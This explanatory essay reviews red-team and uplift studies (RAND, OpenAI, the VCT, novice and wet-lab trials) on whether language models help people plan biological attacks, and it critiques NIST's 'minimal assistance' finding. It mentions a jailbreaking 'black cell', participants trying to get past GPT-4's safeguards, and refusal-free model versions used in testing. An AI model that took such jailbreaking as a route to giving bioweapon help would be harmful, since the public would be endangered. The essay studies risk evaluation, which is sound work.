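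The authors then combined the two averages into a viability score:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility)

This is a geometric mean, which gives a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other a lower score than an ordinary average would. That makes sense because an attack needs both parts to work. In the third scenario, for example, the cell with LLM A scored 4.50 for operations but only 1.25 for biology, the lowest biology score in the study. Its viability score was 2.37, while an ordinary average would have been 2.88.

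#### The scores

The table shows the viability scores of the twelve red cells.

| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight cells with a language model scored 3.30 on average, 0.22 points lower than the four cells without one. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only if the p-value is below 0.05.

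The differences for each model were also far from statistically significant. Cells with LLM A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and cells with LLM B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). No plan in any condition reached the satisfactory range.

Only one cell worked on each combination of scenario and condition, so a single unusual team could change the averages. This may have happened in the fourth scenario, where both cells with a model beat the internet-only cell. The internet-only cell had used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, and Mouton and colleagues suspected that it had underperformed. Without that scenario, the LLM A cells would average 3.45 and the internet-only cells 3.70, so LLM A's small advantage would become a small disadvantage.

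The LLM A cells scored 0.88 points higher than the internet-only cells on the operations part of the viability score (p = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on the biology part (p = 0.68). The gain in operations was the largest improvement associated with a model in the main results. The researchers thought it might be random variation, and they found no conclusive evidence in the chat logs that the cells' better ideas had come from the model.

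#### What the chat logs added

The chat logs and interviews with the cells help to explain the scores. LLM A refused to answer many detailed questions, especially about biology, and its users went back to ordinary search engines. One cell said that LLM A "just saves time". LLM B answered more readily, but it gave useful material in small pieces, and its users had to check what it told them. The researchers thought this lost time might explain the lower scores, but they did not have enough evidence to be sure.

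Users' accounts of a model were a poor guide to how well they did. In the first scenario, members of the LLM B cell said they had succeeded in getting the information they needed, but their plan received the lowest score of any red cell.

Mouton and colleagues found some troubling answers in the logs and called them "unfortunate" outputs. They reserved "harmful" for outputs that could substantially increase the danger from a malicious person, and found none. They judged that the unfortunate outputs generally repeated what anyone could find online, and that no output gave the cells with model access critical information that the internet-only cells lacked.

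#### The cells with unusual expertise

The three additional cells all worked on the third scenario. Two of them, called "crimson cells", had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. One used LLM A and scored 2.12, the third-lowest of all 15 scores. The other used LLM B and scored 1.25, the lowest. Access to a model evidently did not make up for the missing knowledge. But no crimson cell worked with the internet alone, so the study cannot show whether, or how much, the models helped them.

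The researchers added a "black cell" after seeing the red cells struggle to get useful answers. Its members were highly experienced with language models and skilled at jailbreaking, but had no background in biology or operations. They used LLM B and scored 5.24, the highest in the study.

Judging from the logs, the black cell's high score probably does not show that a model is dangerous in skilled hands. The cell got its biological ideas mainly by reading academic papers carefully, and it did not need the model for the central tactics of its plan. Its score is also not fully comparable with the others, because the cell started and finished later and only four experts judged its plan, without the formal discussion. The other plans' scores fell by an average of more than half a point after that discussion. A fall of half a point would have taken the black cell to about 4.7, below the best red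 cell.

The black cell and the weaker crimson cell scored almost four points apart, although both had the same model and scenario. Mouton and colleagues concluded that a team's makeup seemed to matter more than access to a language model.

#### The limits of the RAND study

The researchers estimated that their sample could detect a difference of about one point in viability. To detect a difference of 0.22 points, they would have needed a sample ten times as large. The study could therefore have missed a half-point improvement in plans made with a model's help.

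The researchers tested only planning, and they expected the laboratory work to be harder. They did not test models without guardrails or models trained further for a particular purpose. They also gave reasons why the experiment might have found no effect even if the models were dangerous, including that the participants may have lacked the expertise to imitate real attackers.

In the key findings, Mouton and colleagues state that planning a biological attack was beyond the "capability frontier" of the models, meaning the range of tasks with which a model can usefully help. They did not measure how far beyond it was, so the next generation of models might have closed the gap or remained well short. At the end of the report, they write more cautiously that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk", which is closer to what a study of twelve cells can establish.

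### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-4

On January 31, 2024, six days after RAND's newsletter, OpenAI published a larger experiment, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It tested whether GPT-4 gave people better access to information about known biological threats than the internet already did. OpenAI wanted a test that could serve as a "tripwire", a warning that a model needed more caution and further study.

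The experiment's 100 participants were 50 experts with doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly assigned 25 experts and 25 students to use only the internet, and the rest to use both the internet and GPT-4.

The students used the standard GPT-4 of the time, equivalent to the gpt-4-0613 model that OpenAI sold to developers, while the experts used a special research version that answered dangerous questions without refusing. Neither version could browse the web or use other tools. OpenAI trained the participants to use language models well, and told those with GPT-4 to use whatever source they found most helpful.

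#### Five tasks and five measures

Specialists at Gryphon Scientific, which had also supplied participants and judges for the RAND study, wrote five research tasks. Each task covered one stage in the creation of a biological threat:

- ideation, or choosing what to make
- acquisition, or obtaining it
- magnification, or producing more of it
- formulation, or preparing it for use
- release

Every participant did all five tasks, in random order. Each task involved a different biological agent and process, so that nobody could combine the answers into instructions for one weapon. As a result, the experiment did not test whether anyone could produce a complete plan.

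Participants worked alone in supervised sessions of up to five hours. The median time was 3.03 hours for the experts and 3.16 hours for the students, and only two people did not finish.

OpenAI used five measures of performance:

- Accuracy was a score from 1 to 10 for whether an answer included all the key steps.
- Completeness was a score from 1 to 10 for whether it included the details needed to carry out those steps.
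- Innovation was a score from 1 to 10 for new approaches to the task.
- Time was how long the participant took.
- Difficulty was the participant's own rating of the task, from 1 to 10.

An expert from Gryphon Scientific graded the answers for accuracy, completeness and innovation against a detailed scoring guide, and a second expert confirmed the scores. The human graders did not know whether a participant had used GPT-4. Participants who missed an early step received no credit for later steps that depended on it, so a long answer with many correct details could still score badly for accuracy.

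#### The results

People with GPT-4 scored somewhat higher on accuracy and completeness than those with the internet alone. The table gives the average differences in points on the 10-point scales.

| Measure | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +0.88 | +0.25 |
| Completeness | +0.82 | +0.41 |

OpenAI called this "at most a mild uplift". On two of the tasks, magnification and formulation, students with GPT-4 were about as accurate as experts who had only the internet. OpenAI warned against reading much into comparisons between the two groups, because the students, whose median age was 25, were more educated and experienced than it had expected.

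The other three measures showed no benefit. Scores for innovation were low in every group, perhaps because participants had no reason to invent a method when a known one would work. GPT-4 did not make the tasks feel easier or make people faster, although it had made people faster in OpenAI's earlier red-teaming.

OpenAI suggested that the gain in completeness may partly reflect how language models write, and said that this needed more investigation. A model produces long answers with many details, while a person searching the internet may find a detail and not bother to write it down.

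OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least 8 out of 10 for accuracy, a level it considered more worrying. This count is in some ways more informative than the average, which can rise when a model turns poor answers into mediocre ones without making anyone dangerous. For almost all tasks, more people reached this level with GPT-4 than without it, but these differences were not statistically significant either.

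#### The significance tests

OpenAI compared the groups on five measures for each of five tasks, separately for experts and students, which makes 50 comparisons. If a model has no effect, 50 independent comparisons at the usual 5 percent significance threshold have about a 92 percent chance of producing at least one false positive.

To avoid this, OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent threshold by the number of comparisons. If all 50 comparisons count, a result is significant only if chance would produce it less than 0.1 percent of the time. None of the differences were significant after the correction. OpenAI repeated the analysis with the Mann-Whitney test, which compares the ranking of scores instead of their averages, and reached the same result.

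The finding depends on this choice. OpenAI reported in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy and made no correction. It did not say whether this applied to the experts, the students or both. OpenAI needed the correction if it was searching many results for anything unusual, but it had a good case for a single test if its main question from the start was whether GPT-4 made people more accurate overall.

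OpenAI itself had doubts about relying on statistical significance here. The usual methods mainly protect researchers from reporting an effect that does not exist. In a safety test, it may be much worse to miss a real one, because releasing a dangerous model may contribute to a disaster, whereas a company would only lose some money by delaying a harmless one. OpenAI did not propose a replacement, and it said nobody yet knew how much extra access to information would be dangerous.

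#### Why the experts gained more

The experts' accuracy improved more than three times as much as the students' did. This may be because experts know what to ask and can recognize a good answer. OpenAI read a sample of conversations and found that the experts asked more detailed questions.

Another explanation is that the experts had the version of GPT-4 that did not refuse. According to one automated count, about 10 percent of the students' conversations contained a refusal or technical error, compared with about 1 percent of the experts'. OpenAI also observed that students spent considerable time trying to get around the model's safeguards. Because the two groups differed in both expertise and model version, the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

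Experience with chatbots is a less likely explanation for the experts' larger gains, because about half of the students used language models every day and very few of the experts did. Some participants in both groups had access to GPT-4 but never used it, which may have reduced the measured gains.

#### The limits of the OpenAI study

With 25 people in each group, OpenAI could detect only very large effects. It kept the sample small partly because of cost and time, and partly because every participant would learn something about biological threats. It pointed out that a real attacker could take longer than five hours, work with other people and use a model with access to tools. The experiment tested only access to information about known threats, not laboratory work or the design of new agents.

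Neither OpenAI nor RAND found a statistically significant effect, but they interpreted their similar results differently. Mouton and colleagues at RAND concluded that the models did not meaningfully help, while OpenAI concluded that its research version of GPT-4 may have helped experts. OpenAI suggested that the designs might explain the difference, since it had used a model that did not refuse requests, more participants, a different scoring guide and much shorter tasks for individuals instead of teams.

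### The three designs compared

| | Soice and colleagues | Mouton and colleagues | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Three groups of three or four non-scientists | 45 researchers in 15 cells, 12 of them in the main comparison | 50 biology experts and 50 students |
| Models | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and others | Two unnamed models from summer 2023 | GPT-4, with a version for experts that did not refuse |
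| Internet-only comparison | None | Four cells | 25 experts and 25 students |
| Time allowed | One hour | Seven weeks, up to 80 hours per person | Up to five hours |
| Task | Explore how to cause a pandemic | Write a complete attack plan | Answer five separate research tasks |
| Scoring | None | Eight experts, 9-point scale | Expert graders unaware of who had GPT-4, 10-point scales |
| Main result | Chatbots gave relevant information with few refusals | 0.22 points lower with a model, not significant | Accuracy 0.88 points higher for experts and 0.25 for students, not significant after correction |

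The MIT exercise shows what chatbots would tell beginners in 2023, but not how much they added to a search engine. RAND's experiment can show whether a model greatly improves a complete plan that a team has weeks to write, but it could easily miss a moderate improvement, and differences between the teams may hide the model's effect. Of the three, OpenAI's experiment best isolates a model's effect on individuals, because it randomly assigned far more people and used graders who did not know who had GPT-4. However, it measures only participants' written answers to separate questions, not whether they could turn those answers into a plan. None of the studies compares people with no biology training who have a model with similar people who have only the internet, although NIST was most concerned about people with no such training.

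## Whether the studies support the "minimal assistance" finding

The experiments NIST relied on found small differences between people who had a language model and people who did not. NIST took this to mean that the models gave "minimal assistance" and inferred, in the same sentence, that they did not substantially increase the likelihood of a biological attack. It limited the claim to the best models at the time of the studies.

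The RAND and OpenAI experiments are reasonable evidence that 2023 models did not greatly improve people's written plans and answers. They are too small to show that the benefit was minimal, and they provide little evidence about the likelihood of an attack.

### What a non-significant result can show

A difference that is not statistically significant may be real or may be due to chance. For example, if a coin lands heads six times in ten tosses, there are too few tosses to tell whether it is fair or lands heads 70 percent of the time.

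A study's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80 percent. For two groups of n people each, the smallest effect that a study can detect with 80 percent power, at the usual 5 percent significance threshold, is approximately

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/n)

Here d is the difference between the groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

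OpenAI compared 25 experts who had GPT-4 with 25 who didn't, and did the same with students. With groups that small, a comparison has an 80 percent chance of detecting a benefit only if the benefit is at least about 0.79 standard deviations. A benefit of that size would put the average person with GPT-4 ahead of about 79 percent of the people without it. If the true benefit were 0.4 standard deviations, the comparison would detect it only about 29 percent of the time. Raising that to 80 percent would require 98 people in each group.

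OpenAI's own analysis differed from this formula by using one-sided tests, which test only for a benefit, and the Bonferroni correction. One-sided tests lower the smallest detectable effect to about 0.70 standard deviations, but correcting for all 50 comparisons, if OpenAI did so, raises it to about 1.11.

These figures are hard to compare with the observed gains in accuracy, 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, because OpenAI reported the gains in points and its article does not give the standard deviations. If the experts' scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, their gain was 0.44 standard deviations, well below what the study could reliably detect. If the standard deviation was 1 point, their gain was 0.88 standard deviations.

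According to an OpenAI footnote, the difference in total accuracy would have been significant without the correction, which helps narrow this down. The experts' gain had to be at least 0.47 standard deviations to pass an uncorrected one-sided test, so their standard deviation could be no more than about 1.9 points. The students' gain could have passed only if their standard deviation was about half a point, which is implausibly small on a 10-point scale. The footnote therefore probably describes the experts, or both groups together. An effect of about half a standard deviation is conventionally considered medium, so "minimal" describes it poorly.

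In the scores that Mouton and colleagues published for RAND's experiment, cells with a model scored slightly lower for viability than cells with only the internet. The 95 percent confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. An improvement of 0.8 points would raise the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.3 on the 9-point scale, still far below the 7 required for a satisfactory plan. The experiment therefore gives fairly good evidence that the models did not, on average, turn poor plans into workable ones, but it cannot rule out a moderate improvement.

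### The dispute over OpenAI's correction

Four days after OpenAI published its results, Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, criticized them in *When Looked at Carefully, OpenAI's New Study on GPT-4 and Bioweapons is Deeply Worrisome*. He was willing to accept the experiment's design but thought the analysis understated the risk, probably by accident.

Marcus argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for "fishing expeditions", in which researchers make many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever looks interesting. OpenAI had an obvious hypothesis, that GPT-4 makes people more accurate, and a single test of that hypothesis needs no correction.

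OpenAI made the correction because it was making many comparisons. That reason still holds for particular results, such as a gain on one task, but Marcus is right about the overall question. He suggested a larger study of experts in which the researchers register a single test in advance. This would settle the matter, because nobody could suspect them of choosing the test to suit the result.

Some of Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He pointed out that experts with GPT-4 were more accurate on all five tasks, and compared this to five coin tosses all coming up tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so the results are not independent, as coin tosses are. If chance had put slightly better researchers in the GPT-4 group, they would probably have done better on every task.

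Marcus also noticed that four of the 25 experts with GPT-4 reached 8 out of 10 for accuracy on the formulation task, compared with one of the 25 without it. He read this as a possible fourfold increase in success. But the difference is three people. If the five successes had fallen at random among the 50 experts, at least four would have been in the GPT-4 group about 17 percent of the time. Marcus also chose this task after seeing the results, and the correction is meant to account for that kind of selection.

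The totals across all five tasks are better evidence for his case. OpenAI called GPT-4's effects on how often experts reached 7 or 8 points "moderately large", although the effects were not statistically significant.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security made a similar point in its comments on the April draft. It wrote that experts with GPT-4 had improved their accuracy on "all five metrics", but acknowledged that the gains were not significant. The center seems to have meant the five tasks, since OpenAI saw no benefit on three of its five measures (innovation, time and difficulty). The center thought the pattern suggested that future models might provide some benefit beyond existing resources. NIST had this comment nearly eight weeks before it published the final text.

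### From written plans to attacks

Even a very precise measurement of people's plans would not show how likely an attack is. Walsh argued that the main conclusions of both reports may have overstated the results, because RAND tested only planning and OpenAI tested only access to information.

If Walsh is right, the true risk could be smaller or larger than the experiments suggest. A model that greatly improves plans may have little effect on attacks if most attackers fail for other reasons. But if a model helps the few people closest to succeeding, it may be dangerous even though it barely improves the average plan. As Marcus noted, a single malicious expert who succeeds could be enough.

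Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack, and 20 of them have the necessary laboratory skills, money and materials. If 18 of those 20 could already find the information they need online, a model that explained it perfectly to everyone would increase the number of capable attackers by 11 percent, from 18 to 20. If only five could already find it, the same model would quadruple the number, from five to 20. An experiment that measured how well ordinary volunteers write plans could give identical results in both cases.

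The best argument for NIST's conclusion about likelihood rests on the historical record rather than on significance tests. OpenAI found that detailed methods and troubleshooting advice were already easy to find with a search engine, yet bioterrorism has been rare. It inferred that laboratory access and expertise were more likely than information to be the limiting factor. Mouton and colleagues cite a database of 209,706 terrorist attacks over 50 years, of which only 36 used a biological weapon. Those attacks killed an average of 0.25 people each, and the median number of deaths was zero.

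This record makes it less likely that better access to information alone would cause many more attacks. But it doesn't show what would happen if attackers had a patient tutor, because they didn't have one during most of those years. Biological attacks may also be rare mainly because few terrorists want to carry them out, in which case the record is little evidence of how difficult they are.

### Models that anyone can modify

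In the RAND and OpenAI studies, participants could use the models only through an interface to systems they did not control. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone can then download the model, train it further and remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests, and the developer can no longer monitor its use or withdraw it.

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security pointed out in June 2024 that no published study had measured the benefit of a model deliberately trained on relevant material, such as virology papers. One earlier team had altered a model to make it more helpful with planning an attack, but had not compared it with using the internet alone. The center worried that publishing the weights of future models with serious biological capabilities could create severe risks.

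This is a bigger problem for RAND's experiment than for OpenAI's. RAND's results partly reflect the safeguards on the models it used. OpenAI's experts had a version of GPT-4 that did not refuse requests, which is closer to what a person could get by modifying a model with public weights.

A model with public weights may be less capable than the best hosted one. Mouton and colleagues acknowledged this but warned that future versions might be both more capable and less restricted. NIST's sentence is about "state-of-the-art" models and does not distinguish hosted models from those that people can download and change.

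### What NIST's wording allows

NIST's sentence is more careful than some of its critics suggest. It presents the conclusion about attacks as an inference and limits it to the models of the time. NIST also says AI's effect depends on which barriers stop malicious actors, and gives access to information as a possible example. This is the right condition because it separates the two cases of the 20 capable attackers.

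NIST's claim that research "found" minimal assistance is less well supported. OpenAI said the mild uplift it saw was not large enough to be conclusive. NIST could more accurately have written that a few small experiments had not detected a large benefit.

The time limit is also less informative than it could be, because NIST does not say when the studies took place or which models they tested. Readers have to follow the links to learn that the models dated from 2023. When NIST published the Profile in July 2024, its evidence about the "state of the art" was already about a year old.

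### Testing knowledge of virology

Researchers introduced a more demanding measure in 2025, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Its 279 questions are about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. Virologists wrote and reviewed the questions, and they left out explicitly hazardous material.

Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and the person or model must identify every correct one to get credit. Random guessing would succeed about 6 percent of the time with four statements and 0.1 percent with ten. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts answered 22.2 percent of the questions correctly. They had 15 to 30 minutes for each question and could use the internet, but not language models or colleagues. The leading model of the time outperformed 94 percent of the expert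 virologists, even on questions in their own specialties.

Developers still use the VCT. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) places Beam among the highest scorers on the 107 questions that do not require images, for which the expert baseline is 21.1 percent. It also states that the VCT measures relevant knowledge rather than the ability to carry out biological misuse from beginning to end.

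This progress weakens one reason for expecting uplift to be small. GPT-4's testers found many of its answers vague or wrong, and a model that outperforms most specialists gives far better advice. But the VCT doesn't measure uplift, since the model answers the questions alone. A beginner using the model might not know what to ask or recognize a mistake in the answer.

### Trials with novices

Anthropic tested this more directly with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in trials where novices used the models over an extended period. Zhang and colleagues report that the trials showed notable uplift on tasks related to acquiring biological weapons, and that this contributed to Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025.

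They also criticize some earlier uplift studies for having only eight to ten participants. Even with ten people in each group, a study can reliably detect only effects of at least 1.25 standard deviations. When a study that small finds a significant effect, it is also likely to overestimate its size, because only an unusually large difference can reach significance.

Zhang and colleagues, most of them at the company Scale AI or the biosecurity organization SecureBio, ran a broader trial. They gave novices difficult biology problems from eight sets of tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some of the time the novices had only the internet. The rest of the time they could also use several language models, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, for the later participants, Claude Opus 4. They could then compare the models' answers, which participants in a single-model study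 cannot do.

Ten participants from fields such as English, philosophy and political science answered the shorter questions, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, usually each did one longer task under a single condition. All counted as novices because they had little or no experience with complex biological experiments.

The table shows average scores, as a percentage of the maximum, on four of the tasks.

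| Task | Internet only | Internet and language models |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1 | 27.7 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 |
| A biological coding task | 16.7 | 77.8 |
| Long-form virology | 58.2 | 53.4 |

Zhang and colleagues write that novices with language models were 4.16 times more accurate overall (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). But this figure is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct answer and so exaggerates the change in accuracy. Accuracy rose from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent, a factor of roughly three and a half. That is still a large improvement, and it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

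Researchers also had scores from experts with internet access for four of the task sets. Novices with language models outscored the experts on three, including the VCT, where they scored 27.7 percent and the experts 22.2 percent. On the fourth, a molecular biology test, the experts scored 32.5 percent and the novices 25.3 percent.

NIST's three studies included no such comparison for people without biology training. The difference is large, at least for tasks on a computer, so NIST could not truthfully write today that research finds minimal assistance on such tasks.

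### The limits of the novice trial

The short-answer results depend heavily on ten people. Participants also knew whether they had access to language models, which may have affected their effort. Most people doing the written tasks were hourly staff who got no bonus for good answers. The researchers reasonably argue that this removed the incentive to cheat, but it also means the internet-only group may have scored lower than someone determined to find the answer would.

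Long-form virology, a difficult design problem with several steps, was the only task set on which novices did not benefit from the models. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the models made no difference because every participant received the key scientific paper and did not have to search for it. The result is hard to interpret because they also accidentally left out a required part of the instructions, and some models refused to help. If their explanation is right, models help less once people have a good source, and an attacker who already has the right papers might gain less than the overall figures suggest.

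The models often did better alone than novices did with their help. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 percent, almost twice the score of the novices who could consult it. About half the participants expressed uncertainty when they compared answers from different models, and they may sometimes have rejected the right one. The uplift could therefore increase as people get better at using these systems, even if the systems do not improve.

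Novices with language models were also overconfident. When they said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. A confident mistake loses a point on a test but could waste weeks in a long laboratory project.

The trial's evidence is weaker than Zhang and colleagues suggest when they conclude that safeguards hardly reduce misuse. They report that 89.6 percent of participants with language models gave no indication of difficulty getting past the safeguards. But at least one of the main tests deliberately excludes explicitly hazardous material, so a well-designed safeguard may have had little reason to block its questions, and participants who mentioned no difficulty may never have met a refusal.

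### The case for caution about the tests

Other reviews of the evidence reach conflicting conclusions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) cites one work that found no support in the available literature for a significant increase in risk from public language models, and another that found recent models could provide significant guidance to motivated people. Brent and McKelvey argued for the second view in a 2025 RAND paper.

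The two views are compatible, because even excellent guidance adds little to the risk if people could have found it elsewhere.

Skeptics could also cite the US National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), concluded that as of late 2024 AI models did not meaningfully increase the risk of biological weapons beyond existing sources of information. The same passage refers to earlier work by RAND and to *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), which cites the RAND and OpenAI experiments. These sources draw partly on the same small studies, so they are not fully independent confirmation of NIST's finding. They also predate the models that Zhang and colleagues tested.

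The skeptics' more lasting argument is that carrying out an attack is much harder than passing a test. An October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), a report by international experts, stated that AI systems might soon be able to help people develop biological weapons. But it called the evidence "limited and contested", noted that AI's usefulness varied between stages of weapons development, and warned that evaluations might not capture the real task's full complexity. Zhang and colleagues tested only digital work and describe AI's effect on laboratory work as an urgent open question.

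The main *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025) expressed more concern about how quickly models were improving. It said that rapid progress on tests made it "increasingly hard to rule out large-scale risks in near-future models". This claim is weaker than saying the risk exists, but it is far from NIST's reassurance six months earlier.

The January report also explains why public research may not settle the disagreement. Much of the important evidence about malicious actors and the technical obstacles they face is confidential, and realistic testing is often illegal because these weapons are so dangerous. Outside researchers can measure increasingly precisely how well people answer questions with a model's help, but NIST's conclusion depends on which barriers stop attackers, and researchers cannot see that evidence.

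## The claim that physical production remains a barrier

After its finding that language models give minimal assistance, NIST writes that anyone who wants to make or use a chemical or biological agent will still need "applicable expertise and supporting materials and infrastructure". This reassurance does not depend on how good the models are. Unlike the finding, it has no time limit, and NIST links no study to it.

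The claim is almost certainly true, because nobody can make a physical substance without some skill, materials and equipment. How reassuring it is depends on how much expertise production takes and where people can get that expertise. NIST does not say that the attacker must have the expertise personally.

### Tacit knowledge

Much laboratory expertise is tacit knowledge, practical skill that people learn by doing and cannot fully write down. For example, a biologist can often see that cells are unhealthy before any instrument shows it. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people learn such skills from a mentor at the bench, not from text.

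Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012) makes the main scholarly case for this barrier in *Barriers to bioweapons*. She argues that intangible factors, including skills and how a program organizes its work, limited what weapons programs achieved. She found the same limits in large state programs, in South Africa's smaller one and in that of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. Secrecy made the problem worse because people in hiding cannot share knowledge freely. In a later book with the same main title, based partly on interviews with former American and Soviet-era staff, she concludes that programs rarely achieved the expected results, however much money they spent.

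If well-funded specialists failed for these reasons, a chatbot that supplies information would not have prevented their failure. But there have been few such programs, and many predate modern laboratory tools. States also tend to want weapons that work reliably on a large scale, while a less demanding attacker might accept a result that a state would consider a failure.

Revill and Jefferson reply that information and communications technology has partly eroded tacit knowledge. A video, for example, can show a hand movement that a written method leaves out. They also call tacit knowledge a "slippery" concept, which is fair, since people use the term for everything from handling a pipette to diagnosing a failure nobody has seen before.

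In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (October 2026), Jia, Bostock, Mak and their coauthors at SecureBio try to separate these skills. SecureBio helped run the 2026 trial of novices on computer tasks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but that learning to diagnose unfamiliar failures takes years. They think the simplest forms of misuse need only the basic skills, so a lack of laboratory experience offers little protection.

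As evidence that basic skills are easy to learn, Jia and colleagues point to how many people have them. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, and about 7,500 students enter an international competition in biological engineering each year. But most of these people had teachers, working equipment and no need to hide. There is also a question about AI's role, because if basic skills are already so common, something else must explain why biological attacks are rare. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that basic skills alone would not immediately equip someone to develop a weapon (quoted in Turner, 2026, *October 2026 links*).

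### How the stages combine

An attack has several stages, and failure at any one can stop it. In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera points out that if each of seven stages has a 50 percent chance of success, the chance of completing all seven is less than 1 percent. She concludes that help with some of the stages would leave the overall odds extremely low.

The table applies this reasoning to four stages. All the numbers are invented.

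| Stage | Without AI | AI helps with planning only | AI helps with every stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 40% | 80% | 80% |
| Obtaining materials | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Production | 1% | 1% | 2% |
| Use | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| All four | 0.02% | 0.04% | 0.32% |

Doubling the chance of successful planning doubles the chance of completing the whole chain, from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 2,500. That chance is still tiny because production almost always fails, and even perfect planning would raise it only to 1 in 2,000. NIST's physical barrier is reassuring in the sense that better planning alone cannot make success likely.

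Help at several stages multiplies, however. Doubling the chance at all four makes success 16 times as likely, or about 1 in 310.

The number of people who try also matters. If ten people try without AI, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.2 percent. If AI helps with every stage and leads 100 people to try, that chance is about 27 percent, although each person still has less than a 1 percent chance of succeeding.

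This calculation doesn't account for people repeating a stage that fails. If Olvera's 50 percent is the chance of success on a single try, allowing two tries at each stage raises it to 75 percent, and the chance of completing all seven stages rises from 0.8 percent to 13 percent. A model that helps someone recognize a failure and start again could therefore be useful even if it never improves the first try. The calculation also assumes that success at one stage is unrelated to success at the next, but a skilled person is likely to do well at several. If one person in ten can pass each of two stages, the share who can pass both could be anywhere from zero to one in ten, and it will be closer to one in ten if the same skills matter for both.

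### A trial in a real laboratory

The studies NIST relied on tested research and writing, so they could not show how much AI helps with the physical stages. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory and uses the term "real uplift" only when AI enables an unskilled person to perform a complex technical task competently.

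*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, conducted by the research organization Active Site. The researchers recruited 153 people with no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

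Participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They received safety training, four hours of practice with language models and a goal for each task, but no laboratory instructions. They chose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones, and could try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group had produced them.

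The five tasks imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The three core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The other two tested basic measuring skills and the ability to measure genetic material.

Four people with models (5.2 percent) and five people without them (6.6 percent) completed the core sequence. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of those differences was statistically significant. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with models and 55.3 percent without (p = 0.059). People with models also succeeded at this task about six days earlier.

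Among the 128 participants who attended nearly every session, the difference in growing cells was significant, at 79.7 percent against 62.5 percent (p = 0.025). This comparison is somewhat less reliable because excluding people after random assignment can make the two groups less alike.

The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because someone who gets further in a task passes several steps along the way.

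### A small benefit or none

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical analysis they had not planned in advance. They estimated that a novice with models would be 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind as one without them. The 95 percent credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, meaning that the true value has a 95 percent probability of being in that range if the analysis is sound.

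That range extends from models making success 26 percent less likely to making it more than two and a half times as likely. A value of 1, meaning no effect, is well inside the range, though the estimated probability of some benefit is 85.5 percent. The best guess is therefore a small benefit, but no benefit remains quite plausible.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes "a positive trend", while Olvera emphasizes that the models brought no meaningful improvement across the whole sequence, and the data fit both descriptions.

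The comparison of the core sequence is inconclusive because it rests on only nine successes. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8 percent without models and 40.4 percent with them. At the rate they observed, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised completion from 6.6 percent to about 12 percent.

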